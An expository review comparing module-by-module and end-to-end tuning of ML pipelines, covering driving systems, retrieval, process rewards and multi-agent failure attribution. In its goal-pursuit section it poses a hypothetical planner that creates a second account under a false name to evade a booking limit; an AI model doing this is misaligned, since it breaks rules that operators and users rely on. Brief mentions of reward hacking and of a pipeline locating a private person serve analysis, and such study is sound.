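In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) call such a change a self-defeating improvement. They define it as replacing a model with one that does better on its own test but makes some later model do worse, even after the builder retrains every later model. They assume separate training because joint training is often impractical in large systems. A cloud provider may own one of the models, some models need retraining every few hours and others rarely, and one model may feed hundreds of others with different aims.

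They split the final loss into parts. Let $v$ be the earlier model, $w$ the later one, and $\ell(w \circ v)$ the average final loss when $w$ works on the output of $v$. Let $w^*$ be the best possible predictor of the final result, $w^\dagger$ the best possible later model given the messages of $v$, and $w^\dagger_{\mathcal H}$ the best one of the type that the builder is using. Then

$$\ell(w \circ v) - \ell(w^*) = \underbrace{\ell(w^\dagger \circ v) - \ell(w^*)}_{\text{upstream error}} + \underbrace{\ell(w^\dagger_{\mathcal H} \circ v) - \ell(w^\dagger \circ v)}_{\text{downstream approximation error}} + \underbrace{\ell(w \circ v) - \ell(w^\dagger_{\mathcal H} \circ v)}_{\text{downstream estimation error}}.$$

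The upstream error is the performance loss that no later model could recover from the messages. It is zero for the old form reader and 10 points for the new one. A narrow interface or a local score that rewards the wrong thing raises it. The approximation error arises when the messages contain the information but the later model is too simple to use it. The estimation error arises when the later model could use the information but has too few training examples to learn how.

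Wu and colleagues then looked for self-defeating improvements in a system of the kind found in self-driving cars. A depth model compares pictures from two side-by-side cameras and estimates each point's disparity, which is how far the point shifts between the pictures. A fixed formula turns the disparities into a three-dimensional cloud of points, and separate models use the cloud to detect cars and pedestrians. Depth is $z = C/d$ for disparity $d$ and a camera constant $C$, so a small disparity error $\delta$ changes the estimated depth by about $z^2\delta/C$. The same disparity error therefore causes about four times the depth error at twice the distance.

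One depth model was trained to reduce errors in depth and another to reduce errors in disparity. The local test measured disparity error, and the second model did better on it, with an error of 1.21 against 1.28. But car detection was worse with the second model. Average precision, a detection score out of 100, fell from 39.91 to 38.75 for one detector and from 33.64 to 32.78 for another. The second model was more accurate than the first within 20 metres (an error of 1.21 against 1.32) but less accurate beyond that (1.20 against about 1.11). The local test gave every point equal weight, but car detection depended more on distant points because most cars in the data were fairly far away.

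The drop is only about one point, and with the true disparities the same detectors reached 68.06 and 55.46. Perfect depth would therefore have helped a great deal, even though a slightly better average made detection worse. The specification, "estimate the disparity correctly", was sound, but the score was a poor measure of partial progress towards it.

Pedestrian detection got worse for a different reason. The test counted only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new depth model was more accurate, yet one detector's score fell from 34.42 to 27.64. The other detector's score was unchanged on this measure but fell on a version of the test that views the scene from above. The detectors had trained on pedestrians at every distance, and the noisier points from distant ones probably made a person's shape harder to learn. When Wu and colleagues trained only on nearby pedestrians, both detectors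 did better with the new depth model than with the old one. The detector that had lost most only returned to roughly its original score (34.20), while the other rose from 43.02 to 46.14. Checking the depth model alone would not have revealed the problem, because the fix was to change the detectors' training data.

Improving one module can also fail to help the pipeline when a later module depends on two earlier ones. In a constructed example, two classifiers make errors in opposite patterns, and a later module uses both outputs to predict perfectly. Replacing one classifier with a version that makes no errors on its own task removes information the later module needs. In another example, the improved classifier agrees with the other one on every case, so the later module loses a second source of evidence. As a partial remedy, Wu and colleagues suggest research into stricter interfaces, such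 as calibrated scores, where the model is right in 80% of the cases it scores at 0.8. They did not test this.

### Correcting one module at a time

Measuring how much a better module would help normally means building it. In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2017) instead had people stand in for the improved module. They tested this on a system that captions photographs. A visual detector picks words from a 1,000-word vocabulary to describe the picture. A language model, which never receives the picture, turns those words into 500 candidate captions. A reranker picks the caption that best matches the picture. The developers had trained all three modules separately.

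Crowdworkers corrected the output of one module, the rest of the system ran on the corrected output, and other crowdworkers judged the final captions. The full process cost \$1,850 for 1,000 photographs.

| Module that people corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Visual detector | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

The system's designers had expected the visual detector to matter most, but correcting the reranker helped more. The three separate gains add up to 27.5 points and the joint gain was 29.1, so on average the local improvements carried through to the final result. However, correcting only the activities in the detector's list slightly lowered the share of satisfactory captions, to 57.1%. For one photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed a computer. With the list corrected, the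 language model gave a bear in glasses a low probability and described a person instead, which made the caption worse.

Even with all three modules corrected, 13% of captions were unsatisfactory. Some of these failures came from narrow interfaces. The detector could not report a guitar because "guitar" was not in its vocabulary. For another picture, the list contained "horse", but the language model had no information about how unusual the scene was and wrote no caption that fitted it. The corrections were also limited because workers could remove bad captions from the language model's output but not write new ones.

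Nushi and colleagues call the dependence between modules entanglement. Their method works only where people can read the messages passed between modules. This favors locally tuned pipelines, because end-to-end tuning may leave messages that nobody knows how to correct.

### Separate and joint tuning of a retrieval pipeline

Lawton, Samuel and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches directly for retrieval in *A Comparison of Independent and Joint Fine-tuning Strategies for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. In their pipelines, an embedding model turned the question into a vector, with no query writer. The system then fetched the five nearest passages from 29.9 million pieces of Wikipedia, and an answer writer with seven or eight billion parameters used them to answer. They combined two embedding models with two answer writers and averaged the results over the four pipelines.

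In independent tuning, the embedding model learned from passages that the dataset marks as relevant to each question. The answer writer learned to give the reference answer from passages that the untuned embedding model had fetched. Joint tuning used only the reference answers, without passage labels. It adjusted both models at once and rewarded the embedding model for passages that made the correct answer more likely. Its two variants approximate the pipeline's probabilities differently. Two-phase tuning also used only the answers, but tuned the answer writer first and then the embedding model.

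The researchers tested on HotPotQA, whose questions often need facts from several documents, and PopQA, whose questions are about single facts. Exact match is the percentage of answers identical to the reference, and recall is the percentage of marked passages that appear among the five retrieved.

| Tuning | HotPotQA exact match | HotPotQA recall | HotPotQA hours | PopQA exact match | PopQA recall | PopQA hours |
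|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.3 | 19.1 | 0 | 12.6 | 17.4 | 0 |
| Embedding model only | 11.1 | 21.4 | 3.5 | 18.2 | 30.8 | 0.4 |
| Answer writer only | 28.4 | 19.1 | 23.8 | 32.1 | 17.4 | 2.9 |
| Both, independently | 29.3 | 21.4 | 27.4 | 40.6 | 30.8 | 3.2 |
| Both, in two phases | 30.0 | 25.1 | 61.0 | 41.0 | 33.3 | 9.4 |
| Both, jointly (two variants) | 29.1 and 29.5 | 24.0 and 24.3 | 49 | 41.4 and 41.6 | 32.8 and 33.1 | 8 |

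On average, independent tuning scored within 0.2 points of joint tuning on HotPotQA and took a little over half as long. On PopQA, it scored 0.8 to 1.0 points lower and took 40% as long. On HotPotQA, independent tuning was slightly ahead with the smaller embedding model, but joint tuning was ahead by about a point with the larger one. The largest single gap on PopQA was 2.4 points in favour of joint tuning.

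The separate improvements also worked well together. On PopQA, tuning only the embedding model added 5.6 points and tuning only the answer writer added 19.5. Using both tuned models added 28.0, more than the sum of the separate gains, even though the answer writer had never trained on passages retrieved by the tuned embedding model.

Several features of the experiment favour a small gap. The answer writer is the last module, so even independent tuning trained it on final answers. The comparison therefore tests only whether the retriever needs the outcome signal, and gives little evidence about a query writer or a summarizer in the middle of a longer pipeline. Lawton and colleagues also chose the learning rates, which set how far each training update moves the weights, by the whole pipeline's results on the validation data, so the independently tuned models received some outcome information.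 They then reported scores on the same data. The joint runs reused the learning rates found for two-phase tuning, because a separate search would have taken too much computation, so joint tuning might do somewhat better than the table suggests.

The hours don't include labeling the relevant passages, which independent tuning requires. Lawton and colleagues recommend independent tuning when the dataset already has these labels. Without labels, they recommend joint tuning if good learning rates are known and two-phase tuning if they are not. They did not test pipelines that rerank passages or search several times.

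Surprisingly, the embedding model's recall of the marked passages was higher when it trained on answers than when it trained on the marks. Lawton and colleagues suspect that their local training was weak, because each update compared a question with passages from only eight examples. If so, part of the small performance loss from local tuning came from a poor local training method, not from the lack of outcome information. The rise in recall also suggests that joint tuning had not changed the retriever's purpose. It had little freedom to do so, since the passage vectors stayed fixed and only the question's vector could change.

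### Feedback on steps in mathematics

Researchers have compared local and final feedback for longer in mathematics, where the steps are lines of one model's solution rather than the outputs of separate modules. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) counts work by Uesato and colleagues in 2022 and Lightman and colleagues in 2023 among the first extensive studies of process reward models, which score each step of a solution. The study by Lightman and colleagues is the OpenAI work on process supervision mentioned earlier. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they also released PRM800K, a large set of step labels.

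Step scores are clearly better for credit assignment. Suppose a ten-step solution goes wrong at step seven. Training on the final answer lowers the probability of all ten steps, including the six sound ones. Training on step scores lowers the probability of only the bad step and any steps that depend on it. Final-answer training also comes to favor sound steps, because they appear more often in correct solutions, but it needs more examples.

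Later work kept this argument, but developers such as DeepSeek turned mainly to rewards for final answers. The 2026 literature gives two reasons why step scores became less popular. First, they take a lot of labor, because people have to read and label every step. Second, they are less reliable. A program can check a final answer exactly, whereas a process reward model is itself trained, and *VeriGate* (2026) warns that such models can be biased, badly calibrated and open to reward hacking. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) adds that step feedback can encourage needlessly long solutions unless it is combined with some overall constraint. Its background discussion also notes that models trained only on answers risk learning shortcuts such as memorized patterns.

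Several recent methods therefore treat the final answer as the more trustworthy signal and use step scores to supplement it. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* describes Posterior GRPO, a method for writing code that rewards good reasoning only when the final program is correct. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, use outcomes to train the step checker itself. Their model reads a solution, labels each step as right or wrong, and then predicts whether the final answer is correct. Training rewards only that prediction, but accurate step labels should help the model make it, so training should reinforce them indirectly. A model with four billion parameters, trained on 3,200 solutions, did well on ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in step-by-step solutions.

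Such a checker could in principle start labeling steps by whether the solution is likely to succeed, as roll-out labels do. The ProcessBench result suggests that this happened only to a limited extent in mathematics, where an invalid step usually spoils the answer. In a pipeline, whether a step is valid can easily differ from whether the solution succeeds, as the query containing "California" shows.

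When a task has an exact answer key, as in mathematics, a builder who uses only step scores probably gives up a good deal of performance. The preference for outcome rewards in such tasks gives little guidance for tasks without an answer key, such as the iron-supplement review.

### Joint and separate training in driving systems

Self-driving software traditionally has separate modules for perception (detecting and tracking objects and mapping the road), predicting what other road users will do, and planning the car's path. Since about 2023, many researchers have connected these modules into one network and trained them together. The best-known example is UniAD, which designs perception and prediction to support planning. The choice between local and end-to-end tuning is in principle the same here, except that the modules pass each other vectors instead of text.

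Two experiments with end-to-end driving systems show how much a narrow interface can reduce performance. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) changed UniAD's planner to score candidate speeds on several criteria. UniAD's planner gathers the whole scene into a single vector, and with that design the new objective lowered the driving score, which combines route completion with penalties for infractions, from 45.12 to 40.50. With the same objective and a separate vector for each criterion, the score rose to 59.44. The scene contained the necessary information in both cases, but a single vector could not give each criterion the part it needed.

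*Perception in Plan* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) lets the planner direct perception. The system plans the path one point at a time and looks closely at the road around each point before fixing the next. It scored 90.2 on a planning benchmark, against 88.6 for a version that examined all the points at once. A text pipeline could copy this by letting the answer writer request another search. The request would need its own specification, but the builder could still score it locally. Both driving experiments trained all parts jointly, so they measure the value of a better interface but not how much joint training adds.

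In *Divide and Merge*, Shen, Taş and colleagues (2025) measured how joint training affects the earlier modules. They reproduced UniAD, which trains perception alone and then everything together, and found that the second stage made tracking worse. Their own design, DMAD, uses separate sets of vectors for the appearance and the motion of objects. The two sets exchange only human-readable positions, and no training signal passes through that exchange.

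| Measure | UniAD, perception alone | UniAD, after joint training | DMAD, perception alone | DMAD, after joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection (higher is better) | 0.382 | 0.377 | 0.395 | 0.396 |
| Tracking (higher is better) | 0.374 | 0.354 | 0.394 | 0.393 |
| Times the tracker confused two objects | 816 | 1,381 | 781 | 767 |

A second system, SparseDrive, showed a similar fall in tracking, from 0.395 to 0.376. Shen and colleagues argue that joint training makes room for motion information, which the planner and predictor need, in vectors that had described appearance. This closely resembles leakage in concept models, except that here it made the module worse at its own task. Joint training did raise UniAD's scores for mapping lanes and other road features by 4% to 8%. A lower tracking score also doesn't necessarily mean worse driving, because the joint stage may have traded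 tracking accuracy for something more useful to the planner. But Shen and colleagues report that their design improved prediction and planning as well as tracking, which suggests that UniAD gained nothing from the trade.

Other results are also mixed. In *UniLION* (2025), training object detection and map segmentation together raised the mapping score from 68.3% to 71.7%. *A Survey on Deep Multi-Task Learning in Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports that adding prediction tasks to UniAD made its plans safer. But *ExpertAD* (2025) lowered UniAD's path error and collision rate by using a router that activates only some of its specialist networks, and credits the gain to less interference between tasks. Sun, Lin and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that their jointly trained system, *SparseDrive*, still trails single-task methods at mapping.

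Sun and colleagues also give an example of a module that does not fit the one before it. UniAD's final step adjusts the planned path to avoid detected obstacles. By Sun and colleagues' stricter way of counting, this step raised UniAD's collision rate from 0.25% to 0.61%, and adding it to their own planner raised that planner's rate from 0.12% to 0.30%. When they instead used a check that leaves the planner's candidate paths unchanged and rules out those likely to cause a collision, the rate fell from 0.12% to 0.08%. Both steps have a sensible specification, but the check only chooses among paths the planner already rated as reasonable, so it cannot move the car onto a path outside that set.

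The most useful experiment for a builder involves small robots moving through crowds. In *Unified Prediction and Planning via Conflict-Aware Disjoint Parameter Training*, Seo, Jeon and colleagues (2026) used one compact network both to predict how people will move and to plan the robot's path. They tuned one copy for each task and merged the changes into a single network. In the table, error is the average distance between the predicted or planned path and the real one.

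| Training | Planning error | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned for planning only | 0.397 | 1.983 |
| Tuned for prediction only | 0.889 | 0.497 |
| Tuned separately, largest changes merged | 0.925 | 0.659 |
| Tuned separately on different weights, largest changes merged | 0.404 | 0.595 |
| The same, then a joint stage on the unused weights | 0.364 | 0.510 |

Merging ruined planning when each task could change any weight, but when each task had its own weights, the merged network planned almost as well as the specialist. A final joint stage, restricted to weights that neither task was using, cut the planning error by about 10%, which is a rough measure of what separate tuning alone had given up. The network was then better than the specialist at planning and nearly as good at prediction.

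Seo and colleagues attribute the interference to overlap between the weights that the tasks change. When they took the 10% of weights that each task changed most, 8% of the combined set belonged to both tasks. With the top 50%, 39% did. Two random selections of those sizes would overlap by about 5% and 33%, so most of the increase comes from selecting more weights. The improvement in the merged network is stronger evidence that separating the weights helps. Large language models have far more capacity, so the problem may be milder in pipelines whose modules share one, though the spillover experiments show that sharing can still cause problems.

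These experiments suggest that joint training can help or harm particular modules, depending heavily on how the modules connect. None of them trains the same driving system both locally and jointly and compares how well the two versions drive, so they don't measure how much driving performance local tuning gives up.

### When the loss is small, large or negative

Local tuning should lose little when good labels exist for each module's job, those labels reflect what later modules need, and the last module trains on the kind of messages it will receive in use. Lawton and colleagues' pipelines largely met these conditions. A passage marked as relevant to a question usually helps answer it, and the answer-writing module trained on real retrieved passages.

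Local tuning gives up a lot of performance when the specified message leaves out something that determines the result, as in the concept pipelines that identified birds. Training each module more on its own would not fix this, so the builder has to let the message carry more information or tune the modules jointly. The loss can also be large when an early module makes regular mistakes and the builder tunes the next one only on perfect inputs, as with the form reader. Tuning the next module on the early module's real outputs recovers most of that loss.

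OPTIMAS's gain does not measure the loss from local tuning, because its rivals also ran the whole pipeline to choose their changes.

A negative loss, where local tuning gives the better system, can arise in two ways. The joint optimizer may fail to find settings it could in theory reach, as when tasks interfere in a small network. Or the outcome metric may be wrong, as it was in MONA's coding experiment. A similar problem occurs in driving, where many researchers have judged planners by how closely their paths match a recorded human drive. Shen and colleagues note that on this measure, planners given only the car's own past motion beat planners that use sensors. One of the motion-only planners, AD-MLP, completed none of the test routes successfully in Zhang and colleagues' simulator comparison. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) warns that joint training can teach a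 model the same shortcut, so that it relies on the car's own speed and neglects what the cameras show. A perception module scored on detecting pedestrians cannot take this shortcut.

A builder who is unsure which case applies can tune the modules jointly once, without deploying the result, and compare it with the locally tuned pipeline on an outcome test not used for tuning. The gap estimates how much performance local tuning gives up. If it is small, there is little reason to sacrifice readable messages. If it is large, replacing individual messages with corrected ones, as Nushi and colleagues did, helps locate the interface that causes it.

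A pipeline can also combine the two approaches, with some modules tuned locally and others on final outcomes. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) describes a growing practice in autonomous driving of training perception separately, because it has established methods and large labelled datasets, and training prediction and planning together, because their data is scarcer and joint training helps them more. In a question-answering pipeline, the equivalent would be to tune the query writer and retriever on their own tasks and the answer writer on final answers, while checking that it still relies on the retrieved passages.

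## Can every module meet its specification while the whole system fails?

Local tuning can produce a pipeline in which every module meets its specification and the final answer is still wrong. Each specification describes one module's output, but a correct answer may also depend on conditions that no specification covers.

### An answer that passes every check

Suppose a hiker asks the question-answering pipeline, "Are the trails on Mount Diablo open today?" A wildfire closed them this morning.

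| Module | Output | Local check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query writer | "Mount Diablo trails open today" | Names the mountain, asks whether the trails are open, adds no fact | Pass |
| Retriever | A two-year-old park notice that begins "The Mount Diablo trails are open today" | A reviewer marks the notice as relevant to the query | Pass |
| Answer writer | "Yes, the trails are open today." | The notice supports the answer | Pass |

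The hiker sets out towards a fire even though every module meets its specification. The query would score 12/12 on the rubric in the worked specification, and a word-matching retriever favours the old notice because it repeats the query's words. The answer is true only if the notice is still true, and no specification requires a module to check that. More local tuning would change nothing because all three scores are already perfect.

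### Assume-guarantee reasoning

Engineers who verify software, meaning that they prove a program has some property, know this problem well. They want to check components separately because the number of possible states multiplies when components are combined. Three components with 1,000 states each can have a billion combined states. But a component that passes alone may have the desired property only in a particular environment, as the survey *Model Learning* (2019) points out. Assume-guarantee reasoning therefore includes the environment in the claim. Each component has a contract made up of an assumption about its environment and a guarantee, which correspond to the precondition and postcondition in the contracts programmers write.

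*Assume, Guarantee or Repair* (2022) gives the rule for two components, $M_1$ and $M_2$. To prove that the whole system has property $P$, someone has to find an assumption $A$ such that $M_1$ has property $P$ whenever its surroundings satisfy $A$, and $M_2$ always satisfies $A$:

$$\frac{M_1 \parallel A \models P \qquad M_2 \models A}{M_1 \parallel M_2 \models P}$$

The symbol $\parallel$ means "running together with", $\models$ means "satisfies", and the statement below the line follows from those above it.

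For the hiker, $P$ is "the answer is true today", $M_1$ is the answer writer, and $M_2$ is the query writer and retriever together. If we assume $A$, "the passages are true today", the answer writer satisfies $P$, because whatever follows from true passages is true. But the query writer and retriever guarantee only that the passages are relevant. A relevant passage can be out of date, so $M_2$ does not satisfy $A$ and the rule gives no conclusion.

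The builder can strengthen the retriever's guarantee by having it return only notices dated today, but then the answer writer will often have nothing to read. The builder can instead weaken $P$ to "the answer was true on the date it gives" and have the answer writer include the notice's date. Both repairs still rely on the park to publish correct notices. Every chain of contracts depends on some assumption about the outside world, which the builder has to accept or test in another way.

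The right assumptions are hard to find. People traditionally wrote them by hand, which limited the method's practical use, according to *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013). Some algorithms now learn them by checking possible behaviours of $M_2$ one at a time and keeping those under which $M_1$ still satisfies $P$. This requires a program that can decide whether $P$ holds, and no program today can decide in general whether an English sentence is true.

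### Contracts for systems with learned parts

*Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) proposed applying the rule to systems that contain neural networks, with the network's contract standing in for the network in the proof. Vin, Horowitz and colleagues (2025), in *ScenicProver*, built a tool that combines proofs, simulated tests and plain assumptions into one argument. If tests show that two contracts hold with probabilities of at least $p_1$ and $p_2$, both hold together with a probability of at least

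$$p_1 + p_2 - 1,$$

because in the worst case they fail on different occasions. For $K$ modules the bound is $1 - \sum_k (1 - p_k)$. Three modules that each meet their contract 95% of the time give at least 85%, while twenty such modules give 0, which guarantees nothing. Even if the twenty modules failed independently, all of them would succeed only 36% of the time. These figures also assume that the contracts fit together. In the hiker's case, each module could meet its specification every time.

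Vin and colleagues' main example is an emergency braking system. A radar, a laser and a camera each estimate the distance to the car in front, and a filter passes on the median of the three. The radar's maker guarantees its accuracy if the car in front is wide enough, and the laser's maker guarantees its accuracy in clear air. The camera, which represents a machine-learning system, has no guarantee. When both guarantees apply, two of the three readings are within the permitted error of the true distance, so the median is too, however wrong the camera is. Vin and colleagues proved this step, so they could spend all their testing time on the 65% of cases in their simulator where at least one guarantee did not apply.

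Eight hours of testing showed that the car kept its distance with a probability of at least 94.59%, compared with 91.55% without the manufacturers' guarantees. In a second example, a drone flying along a wall in wind, the figure was 99.81%, compared with 99.61% when the drone was tested as a whole.

The approach works best where a component's required behavior can be stated mathematically. The braking argument also rests on assumptions about the sensors and brakes, and it holds only for the simulator. The simulated camera outputs the true distance plus random noise, so the example does not test a real vision network.

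The builder of a language pipeline can specify format exactly, but not relevance. *MASLab* (2025) examined AgentVerse, a framework in which several language models work together, running on a model with 14 billion parameters. Badly formatted output caused 57% of its errors on one set of mathematics problems and 53% on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. A program could catch those errors where they occur, but it would find no formatting error in the hiker's answer.

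### What checks on single modules miss

Unchecked assumptions also cause failures in working systems. In a case from *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a sequence of language models produced a confident probability for a forecast, even though the later stages had not checked whether the evidence from the earlier ones had any substance.

A module's inputs can also shift when someone changes the module before it. The form database's accuracy fell from 100% to 74% in this way, because the entry module kept correcting mistakes that the new reader no longer made.

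Vin and colleagues say that contracts let a builder recheck only the components that have changed, which should reduce this problem. That is safe when a module has been proved to meet its contract, because the proof covers every input that meets the contract's assumption. A test covers only inputs like the ones it used, so its result may no longer hold if an upstream change alters the module's inputs, even when the changed module still meets its own contract.

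A pipeline can cause harm that no module's specification covers. Suppose someone asks where a particular woman goes running on Tuesday mornings. The query writer searches for this, the retriever finds her public posts, and the answer writer reports what she wrote. All three modules meet their specifications, and the pipeline has helped a stranger find her alone. The builder could tell the answer writer to refuse such requests, since it receives the question. This would help less in a pipeline that splits the request into "Which trails does she post about?" and "When does she post?", because each part looks harmless to the module that handles it.

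### Pipelines that act repeatedly on the world

Separate checks are even less informative when a pipeline's actions affect its next input. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) examines one such pipeline, Boeing's experimental system for keeping a taxiing aircraft on the centre line. A neural network called TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's position from a camera image, a controller steers according to the estimate, and the aircraft's movement determines the next image. The safety requirements apply to the whole loop. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and never turn more than 35 degrees away from it.

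Suppose such a network misreads 1% of its test pictures, all of them taken more than five metres from the line, where it confuses left with right. Once the aircraft drifts past five metres, the controller steers it further out, and the network misreads the next picture too. A network with 99% accuracy could therefore send the aircraft off the taxiway every time it drifts that far.

Text pipelines have a similar loop if their answers go back into the document collection. Suppose the answer writer misreports its passages 2% of the time, and a share $g$ of its answers rely on earlier generated answers, while the rest rely on correct passages that people wrote. If $\varepsilon$ is the misreporting rate, the share of wrong answers settles at the value $e$ for which

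$$e = \varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)\,g\,e, \qquad\text{so}\qquad e = \frac{\varepsilon}{1-(1-\varepsilon)g}.$$

About 4% of answers are wrong when half of them rely on generated text, and about 17% are wrong when 90% do. The answer writer's local score stays at 98% because the reviewer compares each answer only with its passages.

### Can a locally tuned pipeline pursue a goal?

Many systems include a planning module, which reads the user's request and the results so far, then issues the next instruction to the other modules. A narrow specification for it might be "list at most four searches, each for one fact that the question depends on". A broad one might be "issue the instruction most likely to get the user what they want". Under the broad specification, the ideal score for an instruction $y$ in situation $x$ is

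$$s(x, y) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid x, y],$$

the expected final result. OPTIMAS trains its local rewards to predict this same quantity, so a planner that maximizes it is in effect optimizing the outcome metric.

Suppose a user asks for two campsites on Mount Diablo, but the booking site allows only one per person. The planner instructs other modules to register a second account under another name. A form-filling module completes the form accurately, and an email module confirms the new address. Both meet their specifications. The system has pursued a goal and worked around an obstacle, although nobody tuned any module on completed bookings.

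There are good reasons to expect this behaviour from capable planners. A language model has read many descriptions of people getting around rules, so it does not need outcome training to think of using a second account. The other modules let it carry out such a plan, and the more faithfully they follow instructions, the more the system's behaviour depends on the planner. Drexler's warning that coupled services might develop unintended agent-like behaviour applies here.

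Local tuning does limit the planner, though. With foresight approval, a trick that happens to work earns nothing extra. A reviewer can also read the instruction and mark it down if it includes "register under another name". The builder can also withhold the tools for creating accounts.

This defence depends on what the reviewer has to judge under the specification. A reviewer asked only which instruction is most likely to succeed has no reason to mark down the second account. A builder can test a planner's specification by asking whether someone could score an instruction without forecasting the final result. If not, the specification is still the outcome metric, but with the outcome forecast instead of measured.

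Narrow specifications avoid this but rule out good plans the builder did not foresee, such as a fifth search for a question that needs one. One compromise is to keep the broad aim and score the means separately, with limits on accounts, spending, permitted tools and the number of attempts. These limits cover only the tricks that someone thought of. So local tuning alone does not stop a pipeline from pursuing a goal, but it removes the training pressure that would strengthen unforeseen tricks, provided the reviewer judges the means as well as the chance of success.

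### How often systems of several agents fail

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, collected 1,642 runs from seven frameworks in which several language-model agents work together. They first studied 150 runs closely and identified 14 types of failure, which annotators applied with high agreement ($\kappa = 0.88$, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The frameworks failed on between 41% and 86.7% of their tasks. Of the failures, 44.2% came from the design of the system, 32.3% from poor coordination between agents, and 23.5% from poor checking of the result.

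In one case, a generated program passed its checks but was still broken because the checks tested less than the user needed. Two of the repairs that Cemri and colleagues tried raised success by 9.4% and 15.6%. Even the larger gain is well below the lowest failure rate among these systems, so better organization alone did not make them reliable.

The study is good evidence that coordination often fails, but weaker evidence about failures of composition, because Cemri and colleagues do not report how many failed runs had every agent meeting its specification. The agents also received their roles through prompts, without a separate local score for each role, so the study doesn't show which failures might be removed by tuning each agent on its own job.

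### Finding the module responsible

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can tell a builder where a failure began. They gathered 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems, and three experts spent 84 hours labelling the agent and the step responsible for each one. The label marks the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels before discussing them.

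A model that read the whole log at once identified the agent responsible for the failure 53.5% of the time, compared with about 21% for random guessing. A model that read the log one step at a time found the right step 14.2% of the time, barely better than the roughly 12% expected from guessing. On the longest logs, step accuracy fell almost to zero. Counts over many failures were more useful. In one hand-built system, all three methods that Zhang and colleagues tried correctly identified the web browser as the agent that made the most decisive errors.

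Those logs contained only what the agents wrote, not what they received. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recorded both for 220 failed runs of three systems. Its table shows how well a model that could search the record performed when given different information.

| Information available | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full record and the correct final answer | 65.9% | 30.3% |
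| The same, and the ability to rerun the system from a suspected step | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Full record, without the correct final answer | 59.1% | 26.1% |
| Agents' outputs and the correct final answer only | 54% | 17% |

Knowing the correct answer helps the model find the faulty step, and knowing what each module received helps more. Even in the best case, the model picks the wrong step two times out of three.

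The answer also depends on how responsibility is defined. In the hiker's case, the query "Mount Diablo wildfire closure" might have found the closure notice. If so, the query writer would probably be responsible under Zhang and colleagues' rule because it acted first, even though its query met its specification. Chen and colleagues blame a later module if it was supposed to catch the error and missed it. That rule suits a pipeline with a fact checker, but the hiker's pipeline has none, and the rule does not identify a missing check.

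More recent work does not assume that a failure has a single cause. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes the step where a failure becomes visible from the earlier step that caused it, and allows for several causal steps. *ASCon* (2026) can identify several faulty agents in one run, each with its own steps and types of failure. These labels still attribute failures to agents, so they do not describe a duty that nobody assigned.

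### Using final results only for diagnosis

A builder can use final results to find failures of composition without tuning any module on them.

1. Run the pipeline on questions with known answers and record each module's full input and output.
2. For every wrong answer, score each message against its module's specification.
3. If a message fails, repair that module. If every message passes, look for a condition that the answer needed and no specification required.
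4. Add the condition to a specification, or add a module that checks it.
5. Retune the affected modules on their local scores and test the pipeline on new questions.

For the hiker's question, step 2 would find three passes and step 3 would lead a reader to the notice's date. People use the final results to choose which runs to read, but not to score messages or choose training examples. Repeated revision is still a weak form of selection on results.

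In *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025) propose using this kind of diagnosis for training. For a successful run, they divide the final score among the agents by Shapley value, which is the difference an agent makes to the result, averaged over all possible teams of the others. For a failed run, they find the first error and train the agents to prefer messages that repair it. The proposal is theoretical and has not yet been tested in experiments. Like other credit assignment methods, it would reward messages for steering later modules.

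Builders can also use outcomes to choose a module's training inputs but not its target outputs. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, searched simulations of Boeing's system for failures, sorted them by cause, and used the findings to retrain the network, which eliminated several types of failure. If each new training picture is labeled with the aircraft's true position, the network still learns only to report the position, and the failures affect only which pictures it sees. A builder could similarly add more questions about current conditions to the query writer's training set and keep scoring its queries with the same rubric. This seems safer than rewarding queries that lead to correct answers, because a query that breaks the specification still gets a low score.

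Diagnosis does little about rare failures. If a pipeline gives no wrong answers in $n$ independent runs, a builder can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about $3/n$. Showing that it fails less than once in a thousand runs therefore takes about 3,000 runs without an error, and a change to any module may require repeating the runs.

Someone also has to recognize a failure before anyone can diagnose it. A metric that compares answers with references would count an accurate answer about where a woman runs on Tuesdays as a success. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) presents its list of failure types as a diagnostic tool, not a guarantee, and warns that superficial monitoring could make an unreliable system look trustworthy.
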